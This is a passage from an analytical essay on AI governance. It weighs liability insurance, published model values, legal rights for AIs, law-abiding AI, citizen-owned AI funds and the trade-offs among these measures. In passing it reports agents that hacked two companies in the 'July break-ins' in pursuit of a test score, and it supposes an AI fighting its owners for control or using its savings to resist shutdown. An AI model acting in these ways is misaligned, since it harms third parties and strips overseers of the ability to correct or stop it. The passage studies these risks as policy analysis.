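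Insurance may be the hardest part to arrange. In June 2023 the blog Bayesian Investor published a reply, also called *Foom Liability*, which supported requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious laboratories. The blogger first thought such a rule would amount to a near-total ban, but came to prefer it to a pause because whoever bears the cost has better reasons than politicians to study the risk. The title of *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) indicates that insurers have instead been withdrawing from AI. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the frontier companies could insure one another through a mutual insurer that enforces standards and reviews incidents. Each company would then lose money when a rival was careless. But a single disaster large enough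 to ruin one member might also ruin the insurer.

The SAFE draft has a simpler rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this rule ambitious and mention neither a multiplier nor compulsory insurance. Both rules would cover events like the July break-ins, in which agents harmed companies that had not agreed to the test. The rules differ most for accidents that do little damage but have alarming causes. If an AI did $2 million of damage while fighting its owners for control, ordinary damages would be about $2 million, a trivial sum for a leading developer.

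Amodei prefers fault-based liability, in which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this view and agrees with Amodei that liability is not enough without regulation. A fault rule would require courts to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model, a problem Hanson wanted to avoid. Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has also proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

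### Value drift: choosing values and keeping them open

Liability does little against value drift, because people rarely sue over values they have come to share. Someone with this fear would first ask developers to choose their models' values deliberately and publish them. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI describes faithfulness as the foundation. Under this value, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

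A published standard helps against goal drift in a single system, because outsiders can notice when a model departs from it, but it does much less about drift in a whole society's values. If people gradually come to want AI companions instead of friends, models that faithfully serve that wish will speed up the change. The Spec's emphasis on human agency might limit this, depending on how a model acts when what a person wants now conflicts with their ability to choose freely later.

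Publishing values also does not put them into a model. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training exaggerated any imbalance in the data, so a developer could write down balanced values and still produce a lopsided model.

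Even perfect training would not answer Hanson's main objection, that fixing one system's values stops drift only if there is one main system. After foom, the winning AI's values would be the ones that matter. In a world of many AIs, the others can still change, and competition may favour them. Suppose developers permanently fix the values of nine-tenths of the world's AI, and the remaining tenth grows 10% a year faster because its owners drop whatever slows it down. The unfixed systems would make up half of the total after about 23 years.

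The usual reply is to hold every developer to the same minimum standard. A legislature might, for example, require the makers of AI tutors to test whether pupils' opinions shift over a school year, publish the results, and correct any shift that parents had not agreed to. Such a rule removes the advantage of ignoring the problem, but only for developers the law covers. The three proposals in Congress focus on dangerous models and would do little about harmless-looking ones that millions of people use every day. Hashim and colleagues note that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That aim is closer to the drift motive, though such standards can leave open how people use their control.

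Rules that fix values risk lock-in unless they include a way to change those values. A code for AI values could expire after ten years unless an elected body renewed it, and developers could keep older models so that a society could return to them. But revision can also cause drift. Fifty small amendments can each look sensible and still add up to something nobody would have accepted at the start. Reviewers can partly guard against this by comparing each new version with the original as well as the last one.

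People who share Hanson's later worry, that cultures now face too little competition, would oppose a common code that binds all developers. They would want communities to give their AI systems different values and live with the results, so that others could copy whatever worked. The underlying disagreement is about whether competition ruins values or corrects them.

### Collapse: law, ownership and insurance

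The most disputed remedy for collapse is to give AIs legal rights, such as the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. These rights would give AIs a stake in the legal system that also protects human owners.

Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. If an AI with legal personhood and $50,000 in its account did $5 million of damage, its developer might try to avoid responsibility by telling the victims to sue the AI.

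Legislators could respond by keeping the developer liable as well. But a developer who has to pay for everything an AI does will want to control what it does and take its earnings as compensation. The more the developer controls and takes, the less the AI gains from trade and the less reason it has to keep the peace. Supporters of AI rights therefore have to choose how much of their own argument to give up to answer the Pope's.

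Another objection is that an AI with savings could hire people, rent computers and pay lawyers to resist a shutdown that its developer thought necessary. It could also lawfully buy more and more of the economy. All of this assumes that AIs respond to incentives as owners do, which nobody has tested outside simple models.

**Building AIs to obey the law** is a more modest goal. It follows Hanson's earlier advice, in *Prefer Law to Values*, to choose law-abiding robots. Developers would train their models to refuse illegal orders, even from the models' owners, and evaluators would check whether the models refused. People who cannot agree about values often accept the same law against theft, and legislatures already have procedures for changing laws. Obedience to law would also help against a coup, since an AI soldier could refuse an unconstitutional order.

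The July break-ins suggest that training does not yet achieve this reliably. The agents hacked two companies even though they had only a test score to gain. Obedience would also not protect people from a bad law, since a law-abiding AI would collect the tax if a legislature taxed away human savings.

Some people would rather make sure that everyone owns part of the automated economy. A government could set up a fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays each citizen an equal dividend, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. Suppose such a fund owned a fifth of all capital, and capital received all income, as it might after full automation. In an American economy of today's size, about $30 trillion a year, each of roughly 340 million people would receive about $17,600. The dividend would rise with the economy, and most voters would have something to lose if property rights failed. However,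 confiscating the shares would set the kind of example that owners fear, so the government would do better to buy them, and to do so early, while they are cheaper.

Hanson has suggested insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. Such a policy could pay when the share of adults in paid work falls below some level, so nobody could trigger it by quitting. The insurer would need assets that become valuable when that happens. If shares in AI companies would then be worth 20 times as much, an insurer could cover a $500,000 payment by holding $25,000 of them. If people kept their jobs, the insurer would keep whatever the shares earned, which should make the insurance fairly cheap.

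A reader of Overcoming Bias doubted that insurers and markets could still pay in such a strange future. A more basic problem, given the concern about property rights collapsing, is that an insurance policy is itself property. It protects people from losing their wages but not from a coalition that ignores what it owes them. Insurance helps against collapse mainly by turning workers into owners before it happens.

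### Where the measures conflict

A measure that makes one outcome less likely can make another more likely.

| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Central control over AI values | Drift through competition | Takeover, because one person or AI could seize the controls; lock-in |
| Property rights for AIs | Theft of human property | The fall in humans' share of wealth |
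| Spreading AI widely | A single winner | Selection for whatever values grow fastest |
| Tight security around leading models | Theft by a rogue AI or a rival | The leader's advantage, because rivals find it harder to catch up |
| A pause that binds only some countries | Foom in those countries | Foom elsewhere |
| Strong protection for existing owners | Expropriation | Inequality, because governments find it harder to redistribute |

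The conflict over central control is the most serious, because the same powers that would let an institution stop every unwanted change would make it worth capturing. Legislators could limit the danger by having one body write the rules and several others run the computers that enforce them. That would make a takeover harder, but enforcement would be slower and less complete, which leaves some room for value drift.

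Governments could try to reduce the second conflict with a tax on AI wealth. Suppose AIs and humans each own half of everything, with AI wealth growing by 30% a year and human wealth by 5%. To keep the shares equal, AIs would have to hand over 12.5% of their wealth every year. An AI might well regard that as expropriation, even though the arrangement is meant to persuade AIs that owners are safe. A smaller tax would only slow the decline in humans' share.

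Spreading AI widely is less of a dilemma in the short run. A single winner could emerge within months if research accelerates sharply, whereas selection usually takes decades to change who owns what. So someone who takes both dangers seriously can favour many developers now and work on common rules later, provided the rules are in place before the fastest-growing groups are strong enough to block them.

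### Measures that serve more than one motive

Alignment research addresses the widest range of these concerns. If it succeeds, the case for it is strong on takeover by one AI and the collapse of property rights, but weaker on value drift, which could continue even among well-meaning AIs.

Outside evaluators could also serve more than one motive. The people who check whether a model can improve itself could also test whether it steals when it has the chance, or whether successive versions push users' opinions in the same direction. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that outside evaluation can work. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, and evaluators who can only report are much weaker than those who can stop a model. To detect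 value drift, evaluators would also have to study its effects in schools and workplaces.

Hanson's liability rule in principle addresses part of each motive, since its conditions include self-improvement, a great change in an AI's values, and theft. In practice, it would be most useful against theft by individual AIs and the early failures that might precede foom. It would cost little if those failures never happened, so it is one of the few measures that people can reasonably support even if they disagree about the size of the risk.

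A slower pace would give evaluators time to find faults, legislators time to write property law for AIs, and everyone else time to notice that their values are changing. It also has the most serious downside of these measures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and delaying AI research could mean more deaths like his. The case for slowing down is good when someone has a specific use for the time, such as fixing a known security weakness before training the next model. It is much weaker for value drift, because a few extra months matter little unless people have also agreed on what they want to keep.
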